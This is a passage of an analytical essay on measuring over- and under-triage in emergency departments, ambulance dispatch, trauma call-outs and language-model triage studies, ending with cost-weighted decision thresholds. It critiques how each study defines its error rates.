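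A study of children's mental health visits has a more serious gap in its records. In *Overtriage and Undertriage of Children Presenting to the Emergency Department*, Hoffmann, Foster and colleagues (2026) compared triage levels with vital signs, pain, emergency drugs and resources at 15 US emergency departments. They classified 57.1% of the 74,564 visits with enough data as over-triage and 8.5% as under-triage. But the handbook tells nurses to give level 2 to a child who is a danger to themselves or others, and the data did not record whether a child was. A suicidal teenager with a normal pulse and no emergency medication could get the level the handbook requires and still count as over-triaged. Suicide or self-injury was the main diagnosis in 22.8% of the visits, so the 57.1% is probably well above the true over-triage rate.

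The handbook's instruction may still be poor. Nurses gave level 2 to about five in six of these children, so the level does little to help a doctor decide whom to see first. *Reliability and Validity of the Australian Mental Health Triage Scale* argues for a scale with finer distinctions for this reason.

Hoffmann and colleagues also compared nurses' triage errors across groups, adjusting for age, hospital, time of arrival and other factors. The odds of under-triage relative to correct triage were 46% higher for Hispanic children and 28% higher for Black children than for non-Hispanic White children. These odds were 31% higher for children who preferred Spanish than for those who preferred English. Black children also had 17% higher odds of over-triage than non-Hispanic White children.

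Without the adjustment, under-triage rates barely differ by ethnicity, at 8.1% of visits by Hispanic children, 8.3% by Black children and 8.5% by White children. The language difference remains, at 10.4% for Spanish and 8.3% for English. The adjusted figures are better evidence about how nurses treat similar children, but they depend on which factors are adjusted for.

Unequal care can also distort the standard used to judge triage. If doctors order too few tests for Spanish-speaking children, those children will appear to have needed less care, and some under-triage will be recorded as correct. Sax and colleagues' adult study has the same weakness. It found that Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of under-triage than White patients, but if Black patients received too little care, the true gap was wider.

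### One set of codes, two response tables

*Performance measures of the medical priority dispatch system* (Nicoletta, Robitaille-Fortin et al., 2025) lets us see how much the response table alone can change the error rates in ambulance dispatch. It covers 96,099 dispatches in the region around Quebec City, from July to December in 2021, 2022 and 2023. Dispatchers there use the ordinary MPDS codes, but a provincial committee sets each code's priority. P0 and P1 bring an ambulance with lights and siren, P3 lets the crew decide whether to use the siren, and P4 and P7 forbid it.

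The reference standard was the crew's decision about the drive to hospital. If the crew judged the patient unstable or potentially unstable, the case counted as urgent. Nicoletta and colleagues counted P0, P1 and P3 as urgent labels, which gives this confusion matrix:

| Priority at dispatch | Crew judged urgent | Crew judged stable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 18,405 | 57,484 | 75,889 |
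| Non-urgent | 1,082 | 19,128 | 20,210 |
| Total | 19,487 | 76,612 | 96,099 |

Sensitivity was about 94.5%. *Specificity*, the share of non-urgent cases that get a non-urgent label, was 25.0%.

They then scored the same calls, with the codes the dispatchers had chosen, as if each code's own letter had set the priority, counting Echo, Delta and Charlie as urgent and Bravo and Alpha as non-urgent. Sensitivity fell to 90.0% and specificity rose to 32.6%. This standard table would have missed about 1,950 urgent cases instead of 1,082, but sent about 5,850 fewer urgent responses to stable patients. The local table therefore sends roughly seven extra urgent responses to stable patients for each extra urgent patient it catches.

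The published error rates don't show most of this difference. Nicoletta and colleagues define under-triage as missed patients divided by all urgent patients, which is 1,082 out of 19,487 in the local table. But the 5.4% they report is 1,082 out of 20,210, the number of calls labelled non-urgent. Their over-triage figures have the same problem.

| | Local table | Standard table |
|---|---|---|
| Under-triage as reported (share of non-urgent labels) | 5.4% | 7.2% |
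| Under-triage as defined (share of urgent patients) | 5.6% | 10.0% |
| Over-triage as reported (share of urgent labels) | 75.7% | 74.7% |
| Over-triage as defined (share of stable patients) | 75.0% | 67.4% |

Under the stated definitions, the standard table misses nearly twice as many urgent patients as the other table but avoids an urgent response for far more stable ones. The two tables look much more alike in the reported figures, which give under-triage as a share of the calls labelled non-urgent. The standard table labels more calls non-urgent, about 26,900, so the reported gap in under-triage is smaller.

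The change matters even more for particular complaints. Nicoletta and colleagues name allergic reactions, diabetic problems, heart problems and overdoses as having the highest under-triage. Dividing by urgent patients almost reverses the order:

| Complaint | Missed patients | Share of non-urgent labels | Share of urgent patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | 123 | 7% | 36% |
| General illness | 429 | 6% | 31% |
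| Back pain | 15 | 1% | 28% |
| Diabetic problem | 26 | 16% | 18% |
| Allergic reaction | 19 | 18% | 5% |
| Heart problem | 10 | 14% | 2% |
| Overdose or poisoning | 2 | 11% | 0.3% |

Only 18 overdose calls got a non-urgent label, so two mistakes produced a rate of 11%. A committee that used the reported rates to choose which codes to fix would look at overdoses before abdominal pain, where dispatch missed more than a third of the urgent patients.

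The committee changed priorities in June 2023, raising 102 codes and lowering 24. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of urgent patients missed fell from 5.6% to 4.5%, while the share of stable patients who got an urgent response rose from 74.4% to 77.4%. The changes probably explain some of this, but sensitivity had risen by the same 1.1 points the year before, when the codes had not yet changed. The two-by-two count also leaves out many of the changes. They affected 6,263 calls, of which about 622 moved up from non-urgent to urgent. For example, moving a call from P3 to P1 guarantees the use of a siren but doesn't change any of the rates above.

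### The academy's objection

Six members of the academy that maintains MPDS argue in *Lumping disparate emergency dispatch priority levels together creates an assumption error* (Scott, Clawson and colleagues, 2025) that the study was wrong to treat Charlie, Delta and Echo as one urgent group. A Charlie patient, such as one with simple chest pain, needs an advanced crew's assessment whatever it later shows, but the crew doesn't need to travel with its siren on.

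This is a fair criticism of the standard table's 67.4%, since many of those stable patients would have been sent an ambulance driving normally. But if Charlie counted as non-urgent, every unstable Charlie patient would become a miss, and sensitivity would fall below 90%.

The objection explains less of the over-triage under Quebec's own priorities. When Nicoletta and colleagues left out P3, the mixed group with the optional siren, crews found that patients were stable in 66.2% of the remaining urgent calls. Even at P0, the level for immediate threats to life, the figure was 51%.

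Scott and colleagues' point about timing is stronger. Quebec's dispatchers gave an urgent priority to all 1,857 calls about convulsions, and crews judged 60% of those patients stable. Many had presumably stopped convulsing before the crews assessed them, just as the head injury patient had become alert again, and nobody on the phone could have known that the convulsions would stop.

The codes also sort groups of patients by risk, although P4 and P7 are close together. Crews judged 49% of patients urgent at P0, 32.5% at P1, 14.1% at P3, 6.3% at P4 and 4.7% at P7. Under the response table, 57,484 urgent responses went to patients whom crews then found stable. An ambulance service has to plan for these responses, but I would not call each one a dispatcher error.

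The crews' decisions are an imperfect standard too. Chest pain in a patient over 35 is on the province's list of potentially unstable conditions, yet crews classed 70% of chest pain calls as stable. Some of those patients were probably younger or no longer in pain, but crews may also have applied the list loosely. The study also excluded 30,971 calls that ended in a cancellation or a refusal of transport. If most of those people were not very ill, the true rate of over-triage is higher.

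### Trauma centres and the Cribari matrix

Hospitals that treat serious injuries must decide, often before the patient arrives, whether to call out a full trauma team. The usual way to check those decisions is the *Cribari matrix*, which *Attempting to validate the overtriage/undertriage matrix at a Level I trauma center* (Davis, Dirks and colleagues, 2017) describes as the method that trauma centres' guidance recommends. The matrix compares call-outs with an injury score that staff calculate afterwards, and it treats a score above 15 as severe. Over-triage is the share of call-outs that were for patients without severe injuries. Under-triage is the share of patients without a call-out who were severely injured, so the label, here the call-out decision, again determines the denominator.

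*Trauma triage criteria as predictors of severe injury* (Holmberg, Mani and colleagues, 2022) calculates under-triage both ways for six Swedish hospitals. *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation* does the same for Sweden's old and new criteria. *EMCC dispatch priority for trauma patients in Norway* gives comparable counts for ambulance dispatch.

| | Missed patients | Share of those with the less urgent label | Share of those who needed the urgent one |
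|---|---|---|---|
| Holmberg and colleagues | 47 | 11.2% | 28.8% |
| *A prospective stepped wedge cohort evaluation*, old criteria | 50 | 4.8% | 53.8% |
| The same, new criteria | 39 | 7.1% | 49.4% |
| *EMCC dispatch priority for trauma patients in Norway* | 156 | 47% | 15% |

Under the old Swedish criteria, hospitals failed to call the full team for more than half of the severely injured, yet the matrix gives an under-triage rate of 4.8%, just inside the American surgeons' limit of 5%. Under the new criteria, the matrix rate was higher and the share of severely injured patients who didn't get a full team was lower, but neither change was statistically significant. In Norway, the matrix-style rate is the larger of the two because dispatchers labelled so few calls non-urgent.

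The matrix rate also changes with the number of lightly injured people in the records. *Determining the Optimal Cutoff Value for the Reverse Shock Index* avoids the matrix rate because a large number of minor injuries makes under-triage look rare. *Evaluation of the trauma criteria from the Norwegian national trauma plan* has the opposite problem, because the registry leaves out most people with minor injuries who had no call-out, which shrinks the denominator and raises the rate.

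Other definitions are in use. *Calculating trauma triage precision* divides misses by the number of severely injured patients, but unnecessary call-outs by the total number of call-outs. *The advanced machine learner XGBoost did not reduce prehospital trauma mistriage* divides misses by the number of severely injured patients and unnecessary call-outs by the number of patients without severe injuries, so a hospital can't compare that model's error rates with the rates from its own matrix. Washington State Department of Health's *Undertriage Calculation Methods* (2021) includes a manual method that counts only patients who met the hospital's call-out criteria and did not get a team, so a hospital with bad criteria could report 0% under-triage by always following them.

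Changing the reference standard also changes the figures. *Evaluation of a university hospital trauma team activation protocol* puts under-triage at 32% when judged by injury score and 21% when judged by whether the patient needed an emergency procedure. In Holmberg and colleagues' data, 21% of the "over-triaged" patients needed an emergency intervention, compared with 11% of the "under-triaged" ones, so these labels may misidentify which patients the hospitals triaged wrongly. Stab wounds partly explain the difference, since they can need surgery without a high injury score.

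### What a report of errors needs to contain

The first requirement is the full confusion matrix, given as counts with every level separate. Readers can then calculate whichever rate they prefer, as with the Quebec figures, and catch mistakes. For example, Holmberg and colleagues' numbers are slightly inconsistent. Subtracting the 47 missed patients from the 163 severely injured leaves 116 who had a full call-out, but subtracting the 102 over-triaged patients from the 205 call-outs leaves 103. A complete table might have explained the difference.

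A report also needs to state the reference standard, when someone applied it, what they knew by then, and which cases are missing. A good example is *Undertriage of Pediatric Major Trauma at a Spanish Pediatric Trauma Center* (Abril-Molina, Díaz-Rueda and Ocete-Hita, 2026), which reports under-triage of 23.4% and warns that this figure covers only children who reached the centre's intensive care unit, not those who died on the way or were never transferred.

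The report should state the denominator of each percentage in words, because "5% under-triage" could mean 5% of all patients, of urgent patients or of patients labelled non-urgent. It should also give separate matrices for the main complaints and for groups defined by age, ethnicity and language, with raw counts beside any adjusted figures. An overall rate can hide large differences, as in Quebec, where the miss rate was 5.6% overall but 36% for abdominal pain.

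## How AI classifiers err at triage

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 to answer the public's health questions. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that the tool under-triaged 52% of emergencies. This much-publicised figure is a share of the tool's answers about emergencies, and those answers concerned only two patients.

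### The two patients behind the 52%

The researchers wrote 30 cases in two versions each, one with measurements such as vital signs and blood results and one with only symptoms and history. Three doctors set the correct triage level for each of the 60 vignettes: A (monitor at home), B (see a doctor in the next few weeks), C (see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours) or D (go to the emergency department now). For half the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels as correct.

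The tool then received each vignette in 16 forms, for a total of 960 answers. The forms varied the patient's race and gender, whether someone such as a relative had played the symptoms down, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care such as having no insurance. Each answer had to contain a short explanation, one letter and a confidence figure. The prompt required a letter even if the tool would normally ask questions first.

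These are the results for the 30 vignettes with a single correct level:

| Correct level | Answers | Correct | Over-triage | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 128 | 35.2% | 64.8% | (not possible) |
| B | 128 | 93.0% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| C | 160 | 76.9% | 21.9% | 1.2% |
| D | 64 | 48.4% | (not possible) | 51.6% |

Over-triage was more common than under-triage, with 119 answers against 43. Much of the over-triage came from missing information. The tool sent 95% of people with minor complaints to a doctor when they gave only their symptoms, but 34% when they also gave measurements.

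The 51.6% is 33 answers out of 64, and 28 of the 33 concern the same person, a 36-year-old with asthma who had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times. The tool tended to note that the patient could still speak in full sentences, and it then advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The other five concern a 23-year-old with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. All five came from the version of the case that included blood results, while the tool got the version without them right all 16 times.

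During peer review, the researchers added four textbook emergencies: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta. The tool chose D in all 128 answers. Across all six emergency patients, it under-triaged 33 of 192 answers, or 17%. This isn't a better estimate of how often the tool misses emergencies in real use, because the rate depends on which emergencies the researchers chose to include. A referee pointed out in the published peer reviews that if the 16 forms hardly change the answer, the tool has effectively faced fewer than 960 separate tests.

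When a relative played down the symptoms, the recommendation shifted in 32 of 240 answers on the vignettes with two acceptable levels, mostly towards less urgent care, compared with 8 of 240 when nobody did. The published odds ratio is 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), which comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between cases. The raw counts give about 4.5. The relative's remark had no such effect on the more serious vignettes with one correct level, where under-triage was slightly lower with the remark than without it.

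Only 3 of the 480 answers to the two-level vignettes fell below the acceptable range, so nearly all the downward shifts were between two levels the doctors had accepted. Such a shift may not matter much to someone reading advice at home, but in a service where levels C and D select different protocols, a relative's remark would change which protocol the patient gets.

ChatGPT Health also has a fixed response, a message that directs people at risk of suicide to the 988 crisis line. In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the senior researcher describes these alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk", but the counts look more erratic than inverted. The message appeared in 16 of 96 answers to people who had a method in mind and in 25 of 128 answers to people who did not. All 16 messages went to one patient, who got the message every time when describing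 only symptoms and never when the same account included measurements.

### The same cases answered in prose

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, objected that people don't ask chatbots to answer with a multiple-choice letter. They first wrote their own asthma case and gave it to five models, 25 times with lettered options and 25 times with free-text answers. With lettered options, GPT-5.2 picked the emergency department 4 times, Gemini 3 Flash 6 times and Gemini 3.1 Pro never. In free text, all three recommended it all 25 times. Two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

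That result suggested requiring a letter answer caused the failures. But when the group ran the original 60 vignettes, in their baseline form, through six models, free text no longer had an overall advantage. In the table, "patient's wording" means a rewrite that keeps every fact but sounds like an ordinary message.

| Wording and answer | Accuracy on all 60 vignettes | Under-triage on the asthma and ketoacidosis vignettes |
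|---|---|---|
| Original, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original, prose | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's, prose | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

ChatGPT Health had scored 80.0% on the same 60 baseline vignettes, so overall it did about as well as the six larger or newer models. It had made one mistake on the four baseline emergency vignettes, which is the result to compare with the last column, but four vignettes are too few to conclude much.

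Two language models converted each prose answer to a letter. They were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the contingencies. All the under-triaged prose answers were scored as C. A typical answer about ketoacidosis told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues showed that the measured error rate depends heavily on the format. They acknowledge that the format may not be the cause, because the models wrote new answers for each format and may have given different advice. They also withdrew an earlier claim that natural conversation "rescues" triage. They did not test ChatGPT Health itself.

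The asthma case is partly a dispute about the reference standard. A doctor on the team who audited the answers disagreed that the patient needed level D. But when the vignette included measurements that pointed to approaching respiratory failure, all six models chose D in all 12 runs with the original prompt, while ChatGPT Health chose a lower level in 13 of its 16 answers. This is the most convincing failure in the original study because a product that millions of people use told an asthmatic with worrying readings to see a doctor within a day or two, and other models that had to pick a letter did not. The contrast is weaker when the other models answered the patient's wording in free text. One judge scored 7 of their 12 answers as D and the other scored 8, and both scored the rest as C.

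### Only the letter reaches the response table

It is fair to criticize a test that makes a consumer chatbot answer with a single letter, because a patient can read the whole answer, check their glucose and act on the result. But a response table accepts only the label, so such a test is closer to how an automated dispatch or triage system would work. The advice "Be seen today, or go to the emergency department if your glucose is high" has to become a C or a D, and either choice loses the condition.

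The two judges scored the same six prose answers about ketoacidosis, all for the original wording without measurements. One judge scored one answer as D and the other scored five as D, so the difference came entirely from converting the advice into a letter. If one model writes an assessment and a second extracts the label, the second model is part of the classifier, and the confusion matrix has to include its mistakes.

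The free-text answers contained information that a letter can't convey. About 60% of them made the urgency depend on something the model didn't know, and 37% asked the patient a question. A service that collects only letters can't tell whether a model that answered C had all the facts or still needed a glucose reading.

*Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) looked for the effect inside three small open models, using their internal activity to predict whether a case was an emergency. Activity recorded while the models processed the case description separated emergencies from other cases almost perfectly, whether the answer was going to be a letter or prose. The signal was weaker just before a model produced its letter, when the activity mostly reflected the multiple-choice instructions. Some mistakes may therefore arise in choosing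 the letter rather than in processing the case, but 60 cases and three small models are too few to be sure.

The direction of the effect also varied. Requiring a letter lowered accuracy by 17 percentage points in the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, and raised it by 10 points in the larger Gemma 3 12B. An agency would have to test its own model with its own prompt, since results don't transfer even between models in the same family.

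### Mostly too urgent, and mostly by one level

Results for psychiatric cases were very different from the 52%. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) gave each chatbot 112 cases, divided equally among four levels of urgency: routine care, assessment within a week, assessment within 24 to 48 hours, and immediate assessment. Of the chatbots' 786 errors, 763 were over-triage and 23 were under-triage. They missed 5.5% of emergencies. They correctly classified only 19.6% of the cases that needed assessment within a week, which is worse than the 25% expected from guessing.

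The chatbots were off by only one triage level in 94.9% of their errors, including all 23 missed emergencies. In each of those 23 cases, a chatbot advised assessment within 24 to 48 hours for someone who needed it immediately. The chatbots reported high confidence in all 23, so their confidence did not help identify these cases.

Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more (a rank correlation of −0.73). They ranked the cases similarly by urgency and differed mainly in where they set the cutoffs between levels. Weilnhammer and colleagues therefore fitted a rule for each chatbot that replaced its levels with others while keeping their order, then applied the rule to newly written messages about the same cases. Accuracy improved, and the chatbots caught as many emergencies as before. It is unknown whether the rules would work on new patients, but if they do, a service could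 reduce over-triage without changing the model.

The correct labels behind these counts are less certain than they appear. A language model wrote each case to fit a chosen level, and when 50 clinicians rated the cases, pairs of clinicians agreed on average 63% of the time. The miss rate rises to 8.1% when emergencies are defined as the cases that at least three-quarters of clinicians called emergencies.

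Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AcuityBench*, cover general medicine, with 12 models and 527 clear cases from five collections, including the ChatGPT Health vignettes. Each model answered every case once as a multiple-choice question and once as an ordinary conversation, and a further model judged how urgent the conversational advice was. (To reduce random variation, the researchers took the most common of five answers.) Four of the models show the range:

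| | Letter: over-triage | Letter: under-triage | Prose: over-triage | Prose: under-triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 2.5% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.2% | 8.5% | 4.9% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.2% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.3% | 15.4% | 2.5% | 35.7% |

All 12 models over-triaged less and under-triaged more when they answered in prose instead of with a letter. GPT-5.4's accuracy was 77.2% in both formats, so accuracy alone would not have shown that the format made a difference. In emergencies, models often began with mild advice, such as contacting a doctor, and listed the reasons to go to hospital further down. The percentages are shares of all 527 cases, about half of them emergencies, so the same model would show less under-triage in an ordinary caseload, where emergencies are less common.

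Prose doesn't always soften the advice, though. When Weilnhammer and colleagues asked for one sentence on what to do and when, the chatbots recommended immediate assessment in 96.2% of emergencies, slightly more often than when asked for a letter. This may be because a single sentence about timing leaves little room for a mild opening.

None of these models was the newest available by December 2026, so the exact rates are probably out of date, but newer models may still have the same problem. Weilnhammer and colleagues compared older and newer chatbots in four product families. The newer Gemini Pro was 25 points more accurate overall than the older one, but the share of emergencies it caught was 3.6 points lower. The newer Claude Sonnet was 5.4 points less accurate overall, but the share of emergencies it caught was 7.1 points higher.

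### Real patients' records

Hospital notes are often less tidy than vignettes. Benning, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models*, used the records of 16,107 adults who walked into a German emergency department. The models' agreement with the nurses on the Emergency Severity Index ranged from a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.18 to 0.75. The best result came from a prompt that took the model through the scale step by step, and the prompt seemed to matter more than the model's size or design. No kappa exceeded 0.30 on the seemingly simpler choice of whether to send the patient to the emergency department or to an urgent care practice. In a repeat test, the answers varied substantially in 23% of cases.

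In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) found lower agreement for seven models on 39,375 Greek cases. Kappas ranged from 0.18 to 0.47, and the models tended to over-triage. Depending on the model, between 2.1% and 9.6% of answers were unusable, for example because they named a clinic that didn't exist. A confusion matrix usually omits such errors. DeepSeek had the highest agreement but also the most unusable answers (3,794), which the researchers excluded before calculating agreement. A response table has no entry for an unusable answer, so a live service would need a default response.

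A model can do much better with local information. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) tested a DeepSeek model on 236 cases from a Hong Kong hospital, first with only a prompt and then with a system that looked up the relevant triage guidelines and similar past cases. Accuracy rose from 54.2% to 80.2%. With the five levels grouped into three bands, over-triage fell from 68 patients to 30, and under-triage from 4 to 3. Moving a threshold reduces one of these errors at the expense of the other, but this result shows that some improvements can reduce over-triage without increasing under-triage.

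### AI and nurses on the same patients

Wong and Wong compared their system with the nurses who had originally triaged the patients. Of 130 patients whose condition later proved serious, the system had labelled 124 urgent and the nurses 117. But the system worked from the nurses' notes. A nurse had already examined each patient, taken the vital signs and decided what to record, so the result supports using the system as a second reader more than as a replacement for nurses.

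Machine learning has also predicted hospital admissions more accurately than nurses, a task related to but distinct from assigning urgency. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*, researchers collected predictions from more than 500 nurses at seven hospitals over two months. epocrates reports that the model was 85.4% accurate on 46,912 visits, compared with 81.6% for the nurses. The model identified 70.8% of the patients who were admitted, and the nurses identified 64.8%. Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not improve the results, so a second opinion, even from a person, does not always help. The study only compared predictions and did not change patients' care.

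Older comparisons, such as the Lithuanian study described in Hospital + Healthcare's *Is AI better than doctors and nurses at triaging ED patients*, are mainly of historical interest. In that study, ChatGPT 3.5 over-triaged patients in general but was more accurate than nurses in the most urgent category. The two findings are related, because a classifier that rates more patients as urgent will identify more of those who are.

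Studies can overstate the accuracy of both the AI and the clinicians if they check only disagreements between the two. In *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department*, a Saudi study of GPT-4, a consultant reviewed only the patients on whom the model and the emergency physician disagreed. If both had under-triaged a patient to the same level, the consultant would not have reviewed the case.

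### Trials in working departments

Hospitals most need to know whether patients do better when staff use an AI system. The largest recent comparison, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026), covered 18,000 adults at a public hospital in Istanbul in October 2024. Nurses triaged 6,000 with the Emergency Severity Index, 6,000 with the Manchester system and 6,000 with Infermedica, a commercial system that uses answers to questions about symptoms to suggest a triage level.

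| | Infermedica | Emergency Severity Index | Manchester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a doctor | 15 minutes | 25 minutes | 35 minutes |
| Triage errors | 0.93% | 2.17% | 2.70% |
| Complications | 4.42% | 7.15% | 10.25% |

The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with Manchester, a figure that Infermedica now advertises in a leaflet.

There are good reasons not to rely on any of these results. According to the paper, an algorithm randomised the patients, yet the study was observational. An ethics committee approved the study as an analysis of routine care seven months after data collection ended, but the hospital routinely used a different, three-colour scale.

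The error rates come from 300 charts per group, but 0.93% of 300 is 2.8, which is not a whole number of charts. The true counts were presumably about 3 errors for Infermedica and 8 for Manchester, a difference that chance could easily produce. The paper's table scales the errors up to 57 and 162 out of 6,000 and then reports a highly significant difference.

The reported 61% reduction in deaths is even harder to accept. Its published confidence interval (an odds ratio from 0.32 to 0.47) is so narrow that it would require more than 300 deaths among the 6,000 Manchester patients. Over 5% of them would have died before leaving the emergency department, even though the study excluded everyone with unstable vital signs or an immediate need for lifesaving treatment.

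All three groups were in one department and presumably shared its doctors, so seeing the Infermedica patients sooner could have made the others wait longer, widening the gap in waiting times. Boğa warns that the study can't establish cause and effect, but the leaflet's headline says that Infermedica "outperforms traditional methods".

Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage*, a reposted news article, describes a decision-support system for triage nurses. It reports that with the system, the most urgent patients reached critical care more than two hours sooner, average time to discharge fell by as much as 82 minutes, and nurses identified more of the patients who later died or needed intensive care. If those gains hold up, they matter more than any benchmark score, but a news article is weak evidence for them.

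Medical Economics (2026) reports a 13-week field trial at Mayo Clinic Arizona with more than 11,000 patients. The hospital decided where patients received care using a simple rule, which relied on information that hospitals already collect at triage and needed no new software. The rule shortened the average stay by 11 minutes without compromising safety. It costs almost nothing to run, so it is a useful baseline for a hospital considering a language model.

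*AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage*, by Hong, Crowder and colleagues, describes the effect of these systems on clinical outcomes as "poorly defined". Better evidence may come from *Reducing Mis-triage in Emergency Departments (RemEDy)*, a protocol for improving triage accuracy through real-time evaluation and AI.

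## Weighing the costs of the two kinds of error

Moving a classifier's cutoff reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so someone has to decide how many unnecessary urgent responses are worth accepting to avoid one missed emergency. That number and the probability that a case is urgent are enough to calculate which label to choose.

### The rule for two labels

Suppose a dispatcher thinks a caller has probability p of being an urgent case. An urgent label is a mistake only if the case isn't urgent, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_over, where C_over is the cost of one over-triage. A non-urgent label has an expected cost of p × C_under, where C_under is the cost of one under-triage. The urgent label is cheaper when p × C_under exceeds (1 − p) × C_over, which rearranges to:

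p > C_over / (C_over + C_under)

| One missed emergency is as bad as | Label urgent when p exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1 unnecessary urgent response | 50% |
| 9 unnecessary urgent responses | 10% |
| 19 unnecessary urgent responses | 5% |

If missing an emergency is 19 times as bad as giving an unnecessary urgent label, a hundred callers who each have a 6% chance of being urgent all get the urgent label. About 94 of them won't need it, which adds up to 94 units of harm. Labelling them all non-urgent would miss about six emergencies, or 114 units of harm.

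*Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* credits Pauker and Kassirer with bringing this idea into clinical decisions in 1975. Their 1980 paper, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, added the option of ordering a test first, which gives two thresholds. The clinician withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats above the upper one, and tests in between.

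*From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) defines C_under as the extra cost of the wrong choice over the right one for the same patient. If a faster ambulance can't help, C_under is close to zero however ill the patient is. In Norwegian towns, ambulances should reach 90% of top-priority patients within 12 minutes and 90% of the next group within 30, so the harm from under-triage there is mostly that of perhaps 18 minutes' delay.

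Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, also warn against counting the same risk twice. An agency does this if it calls a case urgent only when the patient later deteriorates, and also sets the cost of a miss by the chance of deterioration. They recommend treating the underlying condition as certain and putting the threshold on the risk of the bad outcome.

The rule also needs well-calibrated probabilities. In *Evaluating performance and potential clinical benefit*, Bakidou, Caragounis and colleagues (2026) tested a model for predicting severe injury, built from Swedish records, on 29,709 Norwegian patients. Its calibration slope was 0.79, where 1 is ideal, so its predictions were too extreme. Some patients with a predicted risk of 4% may really have been above 5%, so an agency that applied a 5% threshold to the model's predictions could miss people it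 meant to identify.

### More than two levels

With several labels, each combination of right label and chosen label needs its own cost. Gabriel and Olawuyi (2026), in *IyawoBench v2.0*, give such a *cost matrix* for feverish patients at Nigerian health centres:

| Correct label | Chosen: treat here | Chosen: refer today | Chosen: refer now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat here | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Refer today | 5 | 0 | 2 |
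| Refer now | 20 | 8 | 0 |

Take an invented patient for whom the correct label is "treat here" with probability 70%, "refer today" with 20% and "refer now" with 10%. The expected costs are:

- **Treat here:** 0.2 × 5 + 0.1 × 20 = 3.0
- **Refer today:** 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × 8 = 1.5
- **Refer now:** 0.7 × 3 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.5

The best choice is "refer today", although the patient most probably needs only local treatment. If the hospital were nearly full, the costs for a well patient might rise from 1 to 4 for "refer today" and from 3 to 6 for "refer now". The expected costs of those two labels would then be 3.6 and 4.6, so local treatment would be the best choice.

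Gabriel and Olawuyi scored three language models on 200 synthetic cases under three sets of error weights, and each set had a different winner. When the weights treated missed emergencies as catastrophic and referrals as minor, a rule that sent everyone to hospital immediately beat all three models. Gabriel and Olawuyi call the weights illustrative. The scores for the "balanced" set also don't follow from the matrix above. Llama 3.3 70B narrowly beats Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the published scores, but applying the matrix to the published error counts puts Claude ahead, with a penalty of at most 0.90 per case against at least 0.91 for Llama.

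### Every threshold implies a ratio

The formula can also be used in reverse to infer how a service weighs the two errors. A service that acts at probability p behaves as if a miss were at least (1 − p)/p times as bad as a false alarm. Nixon and colleagues recommend using it this way because doctors can often estimate a probability but not how bad each error would be. In their example, a healthy woman of 40 comes to hospital with chest pain, and a routine urine test finds bacteria. She has about a 6% chance of developing symptoms, so giving her antibiotics now makes sense only if under-treating is at least about 16 times as bad as over-treating. Nixon and colleagues doubt that it is and suggest waiting.

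The same calculation shows the value judgments in a response table. In the Quebec dispatch data, crews judged 14.1% of patients urgent at priority P3, which allows a siren, and 6.3% at P4, which forbids one. If we count P3 as an urgent response, the province was treating a missed emergency as between 6 and 15 times as bad as an unnecessary urgent response. But among allergic reactions with a non-urgent priority, 18% proved urgent, which implies a ratio below 5 to 1. That 18% is based on only 19 missed patients, so it may be chance. If it held up over more calls, the committee would have to explain why it was less worried about missing an allergic reaction than about missing other emergencies.

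Gabriel and Olawuyi's second set of costs, meant for places with nearly full hospitals, looks odd on this reading. Llama 3.1 8B ranked first under these costs, although it labelled 77 of 100 emergencies "refer today". Its average cost over 200 cases was 1.31, so each of those 77 errors can have been assigned a cost of at most 3.4, while sending a well patient straight to hospital was assigned 8. I doubt many clinicians would accept that delaying an emergency is less than half as bad as an unnecessary hospital trip.

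### Comparing classifiers when nobody agrees on the ratio

*Decision-curve analysis*, which the statisticians Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced in 2006, compares classifiers over a whole range of ratios. For each ratio, the analyst calculates the *net benefit*:

net benefit = (urgent cases labelled urgent − non-urgent cases labelled urgent × C_over / C_under) / all cases

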